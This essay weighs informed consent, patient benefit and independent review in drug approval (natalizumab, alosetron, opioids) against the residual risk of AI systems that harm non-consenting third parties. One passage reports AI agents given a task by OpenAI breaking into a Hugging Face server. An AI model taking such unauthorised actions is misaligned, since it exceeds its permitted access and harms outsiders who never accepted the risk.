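# Informed consent and third-party harm in accepting the risks of drugs and of AI

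## What residual risk is, and how a drug's risks come to be accepted

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place. Anything that can hurt people carries some, so somebody has to decide how much to tolerate. Medicine has a settled process for this. A public agency approves a drug knowing that it will injure some patients, and each patient then chooses whether to take it, in the hope of getting better. This process only partly suits artificial intelligence (AI), which can harm its users, as a drug can, but can also harm people who never used it and were never asked to accept the risk.

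*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci et al., 2026), a paper on autonomous robots, explains residual risk with a playground. The builders can keep the climbing frame low, lay soft ground under it, smooth its edges and put up signs asking parents to stay close. Children will still fall, and the risk that remains is the residual risk. Whether it is justified depends on its size but also, the paper argues, on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. The *risk-bearer* is the person who would be harmed. On the playground that is the child, although a parent probably agreed to the visit.

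A *third party* is someone whom a product may harm even though they neither used it nor agreed to its risks, such as a pedestrian near a skidding car. Research ethicists call such a person a bystander. A *benefit-risk assessment* is a regulator's judgement of whether a product's expected benefits outweigh its residual risk. For a travel-sickness tablet, the regulator would weigh relief from nausea against drowsiness and the occasional accident it causes.

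An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as browsing, running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. Someone might ask an agent to rearrange a holiday, and it would look up trains, fill in the booking forms, pay, and email the hotel. If it cancels a stranger's room by mistake, the stranger is a third party. Two companies may have contributed to that mistake. The *developer* built the underlying AI model, and the *deployer* put it to use.

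AI law already uses the term residual risk. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the residual risk is judged acceptable. But as van Lier and colleagues point out, the Act does not fully determine the principles for that judgement, and the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST deliberately leaves the tolerable level to organisations, communities and regulators. Drug regulators have been making such judgements for much longer.

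### The regulator's judgement and the patient's choice

In the United States, a company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found it safe and effective for use under the conditions that its labelling prescribes, recommends or suggests. In its guidance for drug companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), the FDA treats proof of safety as proof that the benefits outweigh the risks, because all drugs can have adverse effects. The finding holds only for the labelled use. A drug with acceptable risks at one dose for people with advanced cancer may be far too risky for people with a mild form of the disease.

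The evidence comes largely from trials in human volunteers, and an ethics board reviews each trial's plan before it starts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, gives the usual trial sizes in *Safe before sale* (2023), its study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. Phase 1 trials have fewer than 100 participants and are used to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials have up to several hundred participants, and phase 3 trials have up to 3,000 and can run for four years.

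With numbers like these, rare harms can go undetected. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, the chance that it kills none of the 3,000 people who take it is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74 per cent. The FDA acknowledges that some uncertainty of this kind is inevitable when it makes a decision, and gives the frequency of rare serious adverse events as an example. So a patient who later agrees to take the drug accepts a risk whose exact size nobody knows.

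In 2012 Congress told the FDA to use a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks, to make the process more consistent and easier to communicate. It left the criteria for approval unchanged, so the framework organises reviewers' judgement without turning it into a formula. Reviewers consider how severe the disease is and how well existing treatments work, then the evidence and its uncertainties, and the tools for managing risk, such as label warnings or further studies after approval.

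The FDA can approve a drug with serious risks if, for example, it acts directly on the most important outcomes of a life-threatening disease or helps patients for whom nothing else works. Sometimes patients can tell early whether a drug is helping, so those who don't benefit can stop taking it and limit their exposure. The FDA is likely to tolerate less risk where many safer treatments exist, and even less for preventive medicines, which healthy people may take. The same side effect can therefore be acceptable in one drug but not in another, depending on what the people taking it stand to gain.

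Regulators judge a drug's benefits and risks for a population, and approval makes the drug available without obliging anyone to take it. Each patient still has to decide with a prescriber whether to take it, given the patient's other illnesses, fears and priorities. The patient accepts the drug's risks through *informed consent*, which is a person's free agreement to a risk, given with adequate information and the power to refuse. The FDA-approved label supports this decision because it must describe the benefits and risks well enough for the patient and prescriber to weigh them.

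A drug's benefits can outweigh its risks for some patients but not for the population as a whole. Suppose a drug treats a painful disease that affects 1,000 people. It spares 100 of them years of severe pain, does almost nothing for the other 900, and causes permanent liver damage in one of every 50 people who take it. If all 1,000 take it, 20 people suffer liver damage and 100 get relief. If a blood test can identify those 100 beforehand, only two people suffer liver damage for the same relief, and the FDA could approve the drug for that group alone. Without such a test, the FDA might refuse the drug altogether, and a patient who would gladly have taken the one-in-50 chance loses the option. The FDA acknowledges that it may turn down a drug whose risks some patients would be willing to accept.

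Ordinarily, a patient is therefore exposed to a drug's residual risk only after the regulator has approved the drug and the patient has agreed to take it. In certain circumstances the FDA also considers effects on other people, for instance when it weighs disease transmission or the misuse of controlled substances such as opioids by people other than the patient. The regulator makes these judgements, and the other people affected do not decide for themselves whether to accept the risk.

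### Drug approval as a model for AI

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" go back to at least 2017, according to *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt argued for "An FDA for Algorithms" because complex drugs, like black-box software, work in ways that outsiders struggle to understand. The idea gained wider attention in 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the Senate for an FDA-like safety review before widespread deployment. A US government agency also invited comments on AI accountability that year, and the Ada Lovelace Institute counted 43 submissions that mentioned the FDA.

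Much of the appeal of an approval requirement is that it puts the burden of proof on the company. Without one, a regulator or an injured person has to show that a product does harm, usually after it has done so. Drug companies have to show that a drug is safe and effective first, and they cooperate because they cannot sell it without permission. In 1937 an untested solvent in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children, and Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects, Congress also required proof of effectiveness. AI Now places great value on a side effect of these laws, which is that companies had to find out how their own products worked.

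The two institutes disagree about where an AI regulator should require approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and concluded that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products, are at least as complex and novel as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It recommended requiring approval for the models themselves, because they are the most obvious point at which risks spread. AI Now did not endorse a new agency and thought the FDA's methods translate best to particular applications, because nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance.

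AI Now's argument is stronger on benefit-risk assessment specifically. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks for the uses on its label, and a general-purpose model has no comparable label. The Ada Lovelace Institute partly concedes this when it lists the FDA's focus on narrow contexts among the limits of the agency's approach. But the Institute's own argument is about timing, and it still holds, because a regulator that waits for a specific application may act only after the model has spread.

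Both reports note that AI harms people other than the user, but AI Now's emphasises this more. It distinguishes the "users" of an AI system, the organisations that buy it, from the "subjects" they use it on, and notes that job applicants, borrowers and people seeking insurance or medical care often cannot opt out. It treats this mainly as a problem of power and information, and as a reason why disclosure to buyers will not protect everyone. But a company whose computers an AI agent breaks into is neither a user nor a subject, so these categories leave out some of the third parties AI can harm.

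The Ada Lovelace Institute includes harassment, cybercrime and biological weapons among the dangers of foundation models, and wants complaint and compensation routes for "affected persons". It also says that the FDA concentrates on risks to life from the use of a product and covers systemic risks less well. But the three main limitations it finds in the FDA model are the range of risks, the cost of compliance and the reliance on industry expertise, and it does not include the lack of agreement from the people at risk.

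More recent proposals have the same emphasis. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on whether such rules would survive in American courts, uses the FDA as a model for controlling development in stages, along with the agencies that certify aircraft and license nuclear plants. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which new AI models would be released only once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (*White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, Bloomberg, 2026).

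The order that President Trump signed in June was milder. It calls for voluntary review and gives the government up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, noted that the text also rules out interpreting the order as a vetting or licensing regime. Cato rejects the FDA comparison because it thinks an agency able to block AI models would probably use that power against companies the government dislikes.

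By the summer, the heads of the AI companies had begun to propose regulators. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for a testing body that the industry would fund and the government would back, modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models. In October 2026, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton returned to the comparison with drugs. He said on a podcast that a company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a medicine, which takes "about $1 billion worth of work". Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as saying that the same process "seems like the very least we should have for AI."

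Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* connects Hinton's proposal with an incident earlier in the year, in which agents that OpenAI had given a task broke into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident doesn't illustrate his proposal well, because the agents were working for their own developer, and a check at the point of sale would have come too late to protect a third party like Hugging Face. A fuller copy of the drug system might have done better, because the FDA also controls the trials that come before sale. But Hugging Face, unlike participants in a drug trial, had not agreed to take part.

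These proposals borrow the idea of an outside check from medicine. Hatheway (2026) says in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that drug companies must run clinical trials under rules the FDA sets, while AI companies face nothing equivalent, and most of the researchers able to evaluate the strongest models work for the firms that build them. The FDA itself is only partly independent, since about half of its budget of roughly $8 billion in 2023 came from fees that the companies it oversees must pay. An AI regulator could copy that arrangement or improve on it, but would have more difficulty reproducing the role of the patient, who gives informed consent to a drug's risks.

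### The argument to be tested

Put in order, the justification for accepting a drug's risk runs like this:

1. The risk-bearer agrees to the risk.
2. The risk-bearer is the person who stands to benefit.
3. An independent body has checked that the expected benefits outweigh the residual risk.

Therefore it is permissible to accept the residual risk.

The argument is that the three premises together are enough to justify accepting a risk, not that each is necessary. If one of them is false of some AI system, its developer can't use this argument, but the risk may still be acceptable on other grounds, as is the small risk that drivers impose on pedestrians without asking them.

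## Why a patient's consent and benefit can justify a dangerous drug

The person who agrees to take a drug is usually the person who hopes to get better from it. Consent and benefit can each occur without the other, but this overlap makes them easy to treat as a single reason for accepting the risk.

In March 2006, six healthy men at a London hospital received the first human doses of an experimental antibody, TGN1412. Within hours all six were critically ill with failing organs, though all survived. The men had consented, for a fee of about £2,000 each, but they had no disease for the antibody to treat. American ethics boards don't count such payments as a benefit when they weigh a trial's risks, because a company could otherwise justify any risk by paying more. The justification for such a trial is the volunteers' consent and the value of the results to future patients.

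Suppose a woman collapses in the street and her heart stops. Chest compressions may well crack some of her ribs, and she hasn't agreed to them, but without them she will die. Doctors sometimes say that she has given "presumed consent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* distinguishes two meanings of this phrase. One is that she has probably agreed, which is false, because being silent while unconscious is not a sign of agreement. The other is that she would agree if she could, which is very likely true. But paramedics can predict this only because the treatment is so clearly good for her, so the justification rests mostly on her benefit.

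### What makes consent valid

A signed form is evidence of consent, but it doesn't make the consent valid. The patient also needs to be capable of making the decision, have adequate information and understand it, choose freely, and be able to refuse.

Doctors have to disclose the main risks, the expected benefits and the alternatives. They can't disclose everything, so courts have used three standards to decide how much is enough. For example, a violinist may need a wrist operation that leaves one patient in 500 with a slightly numb fingertip. Under a professional standard, the surgeon has to mention this risk only if surgeons normally do. Under a reasonable-person standard, the surgeon has to mention it if an ordinary patient would want to know. Under an individual standard, the surgeon has to mention it if this particular patient would want to know, as a violinist would.

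Patients can be told what a trial involves and still misunderstand it. Many participants believe the trial is designed around their own treatment, when its purpose is to produce knowledge. This mistake, which ethicists call the therapeutic misconception, leads them to overestimate the benefits of taking part and underestimate the risks.

Consent is not voluntary if someone obtains it with a threat. Some ethicists also worry about offers so attractive that people stop thinking about the risks, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers tend to think this happens less often than ethics boards fear. A harder case is a poor patient who can get an expensive, life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Her lack of a decent alternative doesn't by itself invalidate her consent. If it did, a rich patient couldn't consent to an unpleasant drug that was her only hope,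 and it would be wrong to give it to her. Many seriously ill people have no good alternative either.

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it must be made. Unconscious people and young children lack it, so someone else usually decides for them. The power to refuse means that a patient can say no and a trial participant can leave at any point. A doctor who explains a risk and then goes ahead whatever the patient answers has warned the patient but has not obtained consent.

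Ethicists generally accept that a patient can give informed consent to a drug even if it has side effects that nobody has discovered yet. Trials would be impossible otherwise. But this means that a person's consent can be valid and still not cover the risk that ends up killing them.

### Why consent matters

A surgeon who operates on a patient who has refused is committing a serious assault, even though the same operation would be treatment if the patient had agreed. Philosophers disagree about why consent makes such a difference.

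One explanation for requiring consent is that it protects people's welfare. Patients usually know their own good better than a doctor does and care about it more, and they also need protection from researchers who are eager for results. This explains much of why consent matters, but it doesn't easily explain the case of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons. Her doctors must respect the refusal even if they are certain that it will kill her.

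Since the 1970s, the dominant answer has been autonomy, the idea that people should govern their own lives by plans they have chosen themselves. That fits the Jehovah's Witness well, but it fits less well with a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. His refusal is hard to call autonomous because it rests on a mistake, yet his doctors still may not force the operation on him.

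A further answer is that consent rules exist to protect people from abuse, such as assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. The Nuremberg Code, which made voluntary consent "absolutely essential" in research, was a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners. This account explains why doctors may not strap patients to tables. But if a doctor explains a serious risk honestly and clearly, and then realises that the patient has misunderstood, most people think the doctor ought to explain it again. Preventing abuse can't be the reason for this duty, because nobody has abused the patient.

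Each account handles cases that another gets wrong, so consent probably serves several purposes, and a substitute may serve only some of them. In a study of anonymous medical records, for example, the main danger is a data leak. Few patients can judge how likely a leak is, and good encryption will protect them better than a consent form. A careful regulator could provide that protection without asking anyone. But consent also gives people control over what happens to them, and a regulator can't exercise that control on their behalf.

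### Natalizumab

In multiple sclerosis (MS), the immune system attacks the protective coating of nerves in the brain and spinal cord. The disease usually starts between the ages of 20 and 50 and can cause numbness, blurred vision and paralysis. In November 2004 the FDA approved natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, a monthly infusion that keeps certain immune cells from attacking the nervous system. Temple (2014), a senior FDA official, reports in the presentation *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* that the drug cut relapses by about 68 per cent compared with a placebo and also had a strong effect on disability. The FDA had only one year of trial data and required the company to supply a second.

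In February 2005, the FDA received reports that two MS patients on natalizumab had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML). A virus that most people carry harmlessly causes this brain infection, which usually kills or severely disables people. One of the two had taken the drug for 28 months and the other for 36. About 7,000 people had received at least one dose by then, but far fewer had taken it for over two years. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, stopped selling the drug and halted every trial. A third case then emerged in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. Two of the three patients died.

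To look for unrecognised cases, researchers invited former trial participants back for examinations and brain scans, and 3,116 took part. An expert committee looked closely at 44 suspicious cases and confirmed only the three already known, according to *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006), a news release from the US National Institutes of Health. This gave a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 17.9 months of treatment. The estimate was imprecise because it was based on only three cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval, given in *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis*, ran from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000, or 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 360. Nobody knew the risk of longer treatment.

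The FDA let a trial resume in February 2006 and called a meeting of its outside advisers for March. So many patients asked to speak that the agency added a second day, according to Pink Sheet (2006), a drug industry newsletter. One speaker, Barbara Crooks, was a 48-year-old who had given up her job as a medical technician and walked with two canes or used a wheelchair. She had received three doses of the drug before the withdrawal and thought it the most effective MS medicine she had taken. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Takes Another Look at MS Drug* (2006) quotes her as telling the committee that "life is all about trade-offs". She was willing to take the risk to have the drug again.

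The family of Anita Smith, one of the patients who had died, also spoke. They said her MS had been mild and that she could still climb stairs and carry laundry. She had joined a trial partly because it offered free medication, whereas her previous treatment had cost $1,000 a month. She received 37 doses. "We were never told Tysabri could result in Anita's death," her daughter said, reading a statement by Smith's husband. The family said they would have stayed away from the trial if they had known.

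The National MS Society surveyed more than 800 patients before the hearing, and BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported that many were interested in the drug's return but unsure whether they would take it themselves. Some of those who spoke were not patients. The Sun Journal reported that a woman whose mother had briefly been able to give up her walker said, "We're willing to take that 1-in-1,000 risk," though only her mother would have been taking it.

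The advisers voted 12 to 0 to bring the drug back. Their chairman, the neurologist Karl Kieburtz, expected more PML and said it was "likely we are going to see deaths", but thought that doctors and patients could strike a reasonable balance. Some advisers wanted to limit the drug to patients who had already tried others without success, but they lost by 7 votes to 5, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Backs Biogen Drug* (2006). The majority preferred to leave that decision to doctors and patients.

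In June the FDA allowed natalizumab back on the market, generally recommending it for patients whom other treatments had failed, which was close to the minority's view. It also required a restricted programme called TOUCH. Only registered prescribers, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it. Each patient needed a brain scan before starting, then checks at three months, six months and every six months after that. Patients had to discuss the risks with a doctor and sign a statement that they understood them. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* warned that nobody could predict who would get PML, that it had no known treatment, and that longer use might or might not raise the risk.

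Longer use did raise the risk. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 566 confirmed cases worldwide by June 2015 and an overall risk of about 4 in 1,000. This is above the 2006 confidence interval, but the 2006 estimate wasn't necessarily wrong, because it covered about 18 months of treatment and many later patients had taken the drug for years. Doctors also learned that the risk depends heavily on the patient. For people with antibodies to the virus, Temple's 2014 figures range from under 1 in 1,000 in the first two years of treatment to 13 in 1,000 in the third and fourth years for those who had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. People without the antibodies face a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

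The warnings have changed accordingly. The Malta Medicines Authority's *TYSABRI (natalizumab) Treatment Initiation Form* (2026) explains these factors, and patient and doctor both sign it. Continuing beyond two years requires another signed form. In the United States, the number of people taking the drug rose from about 37,000 in 2009 to 117,000 in 2023, while the rate of PML rose until 2015 and then levelled off. Researchers cited in Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024) attribute the levelling off to better selection of patients.

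For Barbara Crooks in 2006, all three premises of the argument for accepting a drug's risk are true. She agreed, she had a lot to gain, and an independent body had weighed the benefits against the deaths it expected. Anita Smith's case is much more troubling. She had agreed to take part in a trial under the usual oversight, and on the ordinary view her consent could be valid even though nobody had discovered the PML risk. But if her family is right, she had little to gain and would have refused if she had known about it. It is hard to claim that she agreed to the risk that killed her. Under the 2006 restrictions, patients were told about PML and the drug was steered towards people who had run out of better options, which addressed both problems.

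### Alosetron and the measurement of acceptable risk

The FDA had already brought one drug back in this way. In February 2000 it approved alosetron, sold as Lotronex, for women with irritable bowel syndrome (IBS) whose main symptom was diarrhoea. It relieved pain and urgency, but some patients suffered serious bowel damage, and some died. The drug left the market after nine months. Patient organisations protested, the FDA reviewed the data again, and in June 2002 it approved alosetron for a narrower group of patients under a risk-management programme.

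Johnson, Hauber and colleagues (2010), in *Quantifying Women's Stated Benefit–Risk Trade-Off Preferences for IBS Treatment Outcomes*, measured how much risk women would take to treat IBS, which doesn't kill people. They surveyed 589 women who reported a diagnosis of IBS and analysed the answers of 576. Each woman saw eight pairs of imaginary medicines and picked one from each pair. For example, one medicine might leave her with two weeks of pain a month and a 1 per cent chance of a perforated bowel, and the other with four weeks of pain and no risk of perforation.

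A single choice reveals little, but thousands of them show how much each feature matters to people on average. The researchers fitted a statistical model that gave every level of pain, diarrhoea, urgency and risk a number, known as a preference weight. The higher the weight, the more that feature added to a medicine's appeal. From these weights they could calculate the *maximum acceptable risk*, the largest chance of a given harm that people would accept, on average, in return for a given improvement. In its simplest form the calculation is:

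Maximum acceptable risk = (weight of the better symptoms − weight of the worse symptoms) ÷ (weight lost per percentage point of risk)

Suppose that moving from bad symptoms to milder ones adds 1.8 to a medicine's appeal, and that each percentage point of perforation risk subtracts 2. These weights are invented. The maximum acceptable risk is then 1.8 ÷ 2, or 0.9 per cent, the level at which the average woman would be indifferent between taking the medicine and keeping her symptoms.

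The actual calculation allowed for the possibility that people don't mind each extra bit of risk equally. The researchers estimated separate weights for risks of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 per cent and drew straight lines between them. Women with the worst symptoms on the survey's scale had pain in all four weeks of the month, urgency every day, and diarrhoea more than four times a day. A moderate improvement meant pain in two weeks of the month, urgency on two days a week and diarrhoea twice a day. For that improvement, the maximum acceptable risk of a perforated bowel was 0.86 per cent, which is 72 per cent of the way from 0.5 to 1 per cent. At that risk, the appeal lost between 0 and 0.5 per cent, plus 72 per cent of the further loss between 0.5 and 1 per cent, equalled the appeal of the milder symptoms. Between eight and nine women in every 1,000 would have a perforated bowel and need surgery.

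The other results made sense. Women would accept a 1.37 per cent risk of perforation for complete relief, but only 0.03 per cent for a slight improvement. They would accept a higher risk of an impacted bowel, which is less serious. Women with more severe symptoms accepted more risk than women with milder ones. Johnson and colleagues noted that the risks women would accept for worthwhile improvements were well above the estimated rates of these harms with the drug, which suggests that many women would have judged the drug worth taking.

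These estimates are uncertain because the choices were hypothetical, and a woman might feel differently about actually taking the drug. The 1.37 per cent figure is also an extrapolation, since the survey never offered a risk above 1 per cent, while the 0.86 per cent figure lies inside the range that women considered. GlaxoSmithKline, the company behind Lotronex, paid for the study.

*Multiple sclerosis patients' benefit-risk preferences* applied the same method to 651 people with MS. The average patient would accept a 0.38 per cent annual risk of death or disability from PML if relapses fell from four to one and the disease took five years to progress instead of three. That is almost four times the 1 in 1,000 risk that the FDA's advisers considered, which was spread over about a year and a half. So the patients who testified in 2006 were not unusually reckless.

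Averages hide considerable differences in how much risk patients will accept, however. *What Is the Consensus Value of Patients' Treatment-Risk Tolerance?* (2026) pooled choice experiments involving 2,247 people with inflammatory bowel disease. A risk-tolerant group, about 53 per cent of them, would accept a 9.5 per cent chance of serious infection over a year for one extra month without symptoms. A more cautious group, another 35 per cent, would accept a 5.8 per cent chance. An editorial in the journal *Neurology*, quoted in the Cleveland Clinic's *A Window Into Patients' Perceptions of the Risks of Multiple Sclerosis Therapies*, expressed concern at how many MS patients seemed averse to any risk for what others would consider a reasonable benefit.

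A maximum acceptable risk therefore helps support the second and third premises, because it lets a regulator count benefits as patients value them, though it can't establish the first. If the average maximum is 0.86 per cent and a drug's risk is 0.5 per cent, a regulator has good reason to make the drug available, but a patient whose own limit is 0.1 per cent still has good reason to refuse it.

### Consent without understanding

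A signed consent form is only as good as the patient's understanding of the risk. The natalizumab forms are unusually direct, and the risk of PML had been in the news for years. But *A systematic review to explore patients' MS knowledge and MS risk knowledge* reports that when Heesen and colleagues tested what MS patients knew, 51.5 per cent underestimated the risk of PML after two years of treatment. Only 29.3 per cent correctly answered how much a weakened immune system raises the risk.

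Longer explanations may not solve this. A form that lists every serious risk can be too long for patients to take in, so a doctor may have to choose between telling them everything and helping them understand the main points.

Some philosophers think that poor understanding doesn't matter much, as long as the patient had a fair opportunity to understand and nobody deceived them. This is a reasonable account of when a doctor has done nothing wrong. But the first premise is that the risk-bearer agrees to the risk, and a patient who thinks the risk is half its real size has agreed to a smaller one. For a large minority of patients, and perhaps for most, the premise is only roughly true. This is one reason not to rely on consent alone to justify the risk, and to keep an independent check even when every patient has signed.

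### Drugs that willing patients cannot have

The independent check can also stop people from taking a risk they want to take. Abigail Burroughs, an American student, died of cancer in 2001, aged 21, after failing to get a drug still in trials. A group founded in her name sued the FDA, and in 2007 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to drugs the agency hasn't approved. These patients were willing to accept the risk and hoped to benefit, but the FDA had not found that the drugs' benefits outweighed their risks.

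The most obvious objection to keeping unproven drugs from dying patients is that it is paternalistic towards people with nothing to lose. A dying adult who understands that a drug is unproven seems like the person whose choice should count. Consent doesn't normally entitle anyone to a treatment. For example, a patient who agrees to a transplant can't jump the queue for a kidney, because another patient needs it. But that reason doesn't apply when a company has plenty of a drug and is willing to sell it.

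The FDA has better arguments for its position. Without trials, patients have little reliable information to guide their choice, and companies would have less reason to run trials if they could sell drugs without finishing them. Desperate people are also easy to exploit. These arguments are strong for an untested drug but weaker for one that has passed its early trials, and in 2018 Congress accepted part of the objection to the FDA's position. The Right to Try Act lets patients with life-threatening illnesses who have exhausted the approved treatments take a drug that has completed a phase 1 trial, without the FDA's permission, if the company agrees to supply it.

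Restrictions short of a ban have drawbacks too. IFFGD, a foundation for people with bowel disorders, complained that risk-management programmes had disproportionately burdened IBS patients. The alosetron programme made the drug harder to get for some women who wanted it and would have been safe enough taking it.

### Research on people who cannot consent

Doctors can't improve treatment for cardiac arrest or severe head injury without testing it on people who have just suffered one, and these people can't read a consent form. Since 1996 an FDA regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed some of this research to go ahead without consent. The conditions are strict:

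- The patients must be in a life-threatening situation, and the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory.
- There must be no time to get permission from a relative or other representative before the treatment has to start, and no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance.
- Taking part must offer each patient the prospect of direct benefit, and the risks must be reasonable given the patient's condition and the standard treatment.
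- The research must be impracticable without the exception.

Several safeguards then replace the missing consent. An ethics board must approve the study, with the agreement of a doctor who has no part in it. Researchers must consult representatives of the communities where the study will run, and publish its plans and risks before it starts. An independent committee must monitor the data. Researchers must also keep trying to reach a representative or family member within the time the treatment allows, and a family member can object on the patient's behalf. They must tell the patient or family what happened as soon as they can, and the patient can leave the study.

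Community consultation isn't a vote, and a patient's neighbours can't consent for them, so the justification depends heavily on the prospect of benefit. A trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute for badly injured patients, illustrates this. It began in 2003, and people could opt out by wearing a special bracelet. Few ethicists objected to using the substitute in ambulances, which carried no blood. But the trial continued after patients reached hospital, where doctors could have given them real blood. Critics argued that by then patients no longer stood to benefit from the study, so there was little to justify including them.

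When either consent or benefit is missing, the rules require more of the other. Emergency patients haven't consented, so the research must offer them a prospect of benefit. The volunteers in the TGN1412 trial had nothing to gain medically, so they had to consent themselves, and no relative could have consented for them.

Children in research may be unable to give valid consent and may not benefit from the study. Parents give permission for a young child, and researchers also ask the child to agree if the child is old enough. If the study could help the child, its risks can be substantial, as long as the expected benefit justifies them and compares well with the alternatives. If it can't, American rules generally allow only minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life or a routine medical examination. They allow slightly more if the child has the condition under study and the research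 is likely to produce vital knowledge about it. Riskier studies need special approval from the head of the FDA, after expert and public review. Taking a little blood from a healthy child would normally be acceptable, but giving the child the first dose of an untested antibody would not, even with the parents' permission.

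## Medical risks to people who did not take the drug or join the study

Medicines can also injure people who are neither patients nor trial volunteers. A toddler may swallow a grandparent's painkillers, and a man may catch a live vaccine virus while changing his baby's nappy. Neither agreed to a risk or stood to gain from the product, so the first two premises of the argument for accepting a drug's risk are false for them. Only the independent check remains, so it matters a great deal whether the regulator considers harm to people like them.

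Konnoth (2019) argues in *Drugs' Other Side-Effects* that the only effects the FDA considers systematically are a drug's direct physical effects on the person who takes it. The agency often doesn't consider harm to other people, and when it does, it is usually because Congress has told it to. For example, a 1970 law on poison prevention led to the special packaging that keeps children out of medicine bottles.

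In 2012 the FDA's advisers considered Truvada, a pill that prevents HIV infection. A speaker at the hearing warned that if the pill made condoms less common, people who weren't taking it, especially women, would find it harder to insist on condoms. According to Konnoth, the committee never addressed the point. The evidence that such pills make people less careful was far from conclusive, so the warning may have been wrong. But nobody had collected the data to test it, because the trials studied the people taking the pill.

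### Opioids

Opioids are painkillers related to morphine. They relieve severe pain, but they are addictive, and an overdose can stop a person's breathing. Other people can easily get a patient's tablets by stealing them, buying them or finding them in a bathroom cabinet. More than 107,000 people in the United States died of drug overdoses in 2021, and over 80,000 of those deaths involved opioids, according to Brillient's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023). The count includes illegal opioids as well as prescribed ones.

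The best-known prescription opioid is OxyContin, which the FDA approved in 1995. Each tablet released its dose slowly, and the agency expected this to make the drug less attractive to people who wanted a high. But people found that they could crush the tablets and get the whole dose at once. The label's warning not to crush them may have taught some people how to misuse the drug. The number of people who said they had used OxyContin for non-medical purposes rose from about 400,000 in 1999 to 2.8 million in 2003.

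For most drugs, the FDA can learn enough from trials in which patients take the drug as directed, but opioid trials don't show what happens when a patient's teenage son finds the tablets. In 2016 the FDA asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, how it should take account of the opioid epidemic. Their 2017 report recommended "a comprehensive, systems approach" that brings public health into every decision about opioids. The report said the FDA should consider how its decisions affect the illegal market, for example, and should review all the opioids already on sale.

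Making a prescription drug harder to misuse could leave the public no safer if people switch to illegal drugs. In 2010 the manufacturer of OxyContin replaced the original tablet with one that was harder to crush. Deaths from heroin rose steadily between 2011 and 2015, and some studies suggest that people who could no longer snort or inject OxyContin had switched to heroin. FDA researchers found no evidence of this switch. In 2020 the agency's advisers voted 20 to 7 that the new tablet had reduced snorting and injecting. But they also voted 26 to 2 that there was no convincing evidence that it had reduced overall misuse, and 26 to 1 that there was no convincing evidence that it had reduced overdoses.

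The FDA has since helped to build SOURCE, a computer model of the epidemic that simulates how people move between misuse, addiction, treatment and overdose. Officials can use it to compare policies before adopting one. But Brillient's experts note that it leaves out counterfeit pills and other illegal drugs that people take alongside opioids, although more than 60 per cent of opioid deaths in 2018 involved another kind of drug. So the model can't yet predict how many outsiders a new painkiller will harm.

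### Opana ER

Opana ER was a slow-release form of oxymorphone, an opioid stronger than the one in OxyContin. The FDA approved it in 2006. Four years later its manufacturer, Endo, applied to sell a harder tablet that would be difficult to crush and snort. The FDA first refused because people could still cut up the tablet and inject it. It approved the new version in December 2011 but didn't let Endo describe it as abuse-deterrent.

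People who had been snorting the drug began to inject it instead. The new tablet was expensive and took more liquid to dissolve, and its effect wore off so quickly that people injected often. All of this encouraged them to share needles and other equipment, which spread HIV and hepatitis C. In rural Scott County, Indiana, doctors diagnosed 181 people with HIV within about a year, most of whom had injected the drug. Injecting it also caused a dangerous blood-clotting disorder.

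The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had linked the drug to the clotting disorder by 2013 and to the infections by 2015. In March 2017 the FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. Members of the minority pointed out that it was still a useful painkiller for patients who took it as prescribed. In June the FDA asked Endo to stop selling the drug, and Endo agreed. This was the first time the agency had acted to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse.

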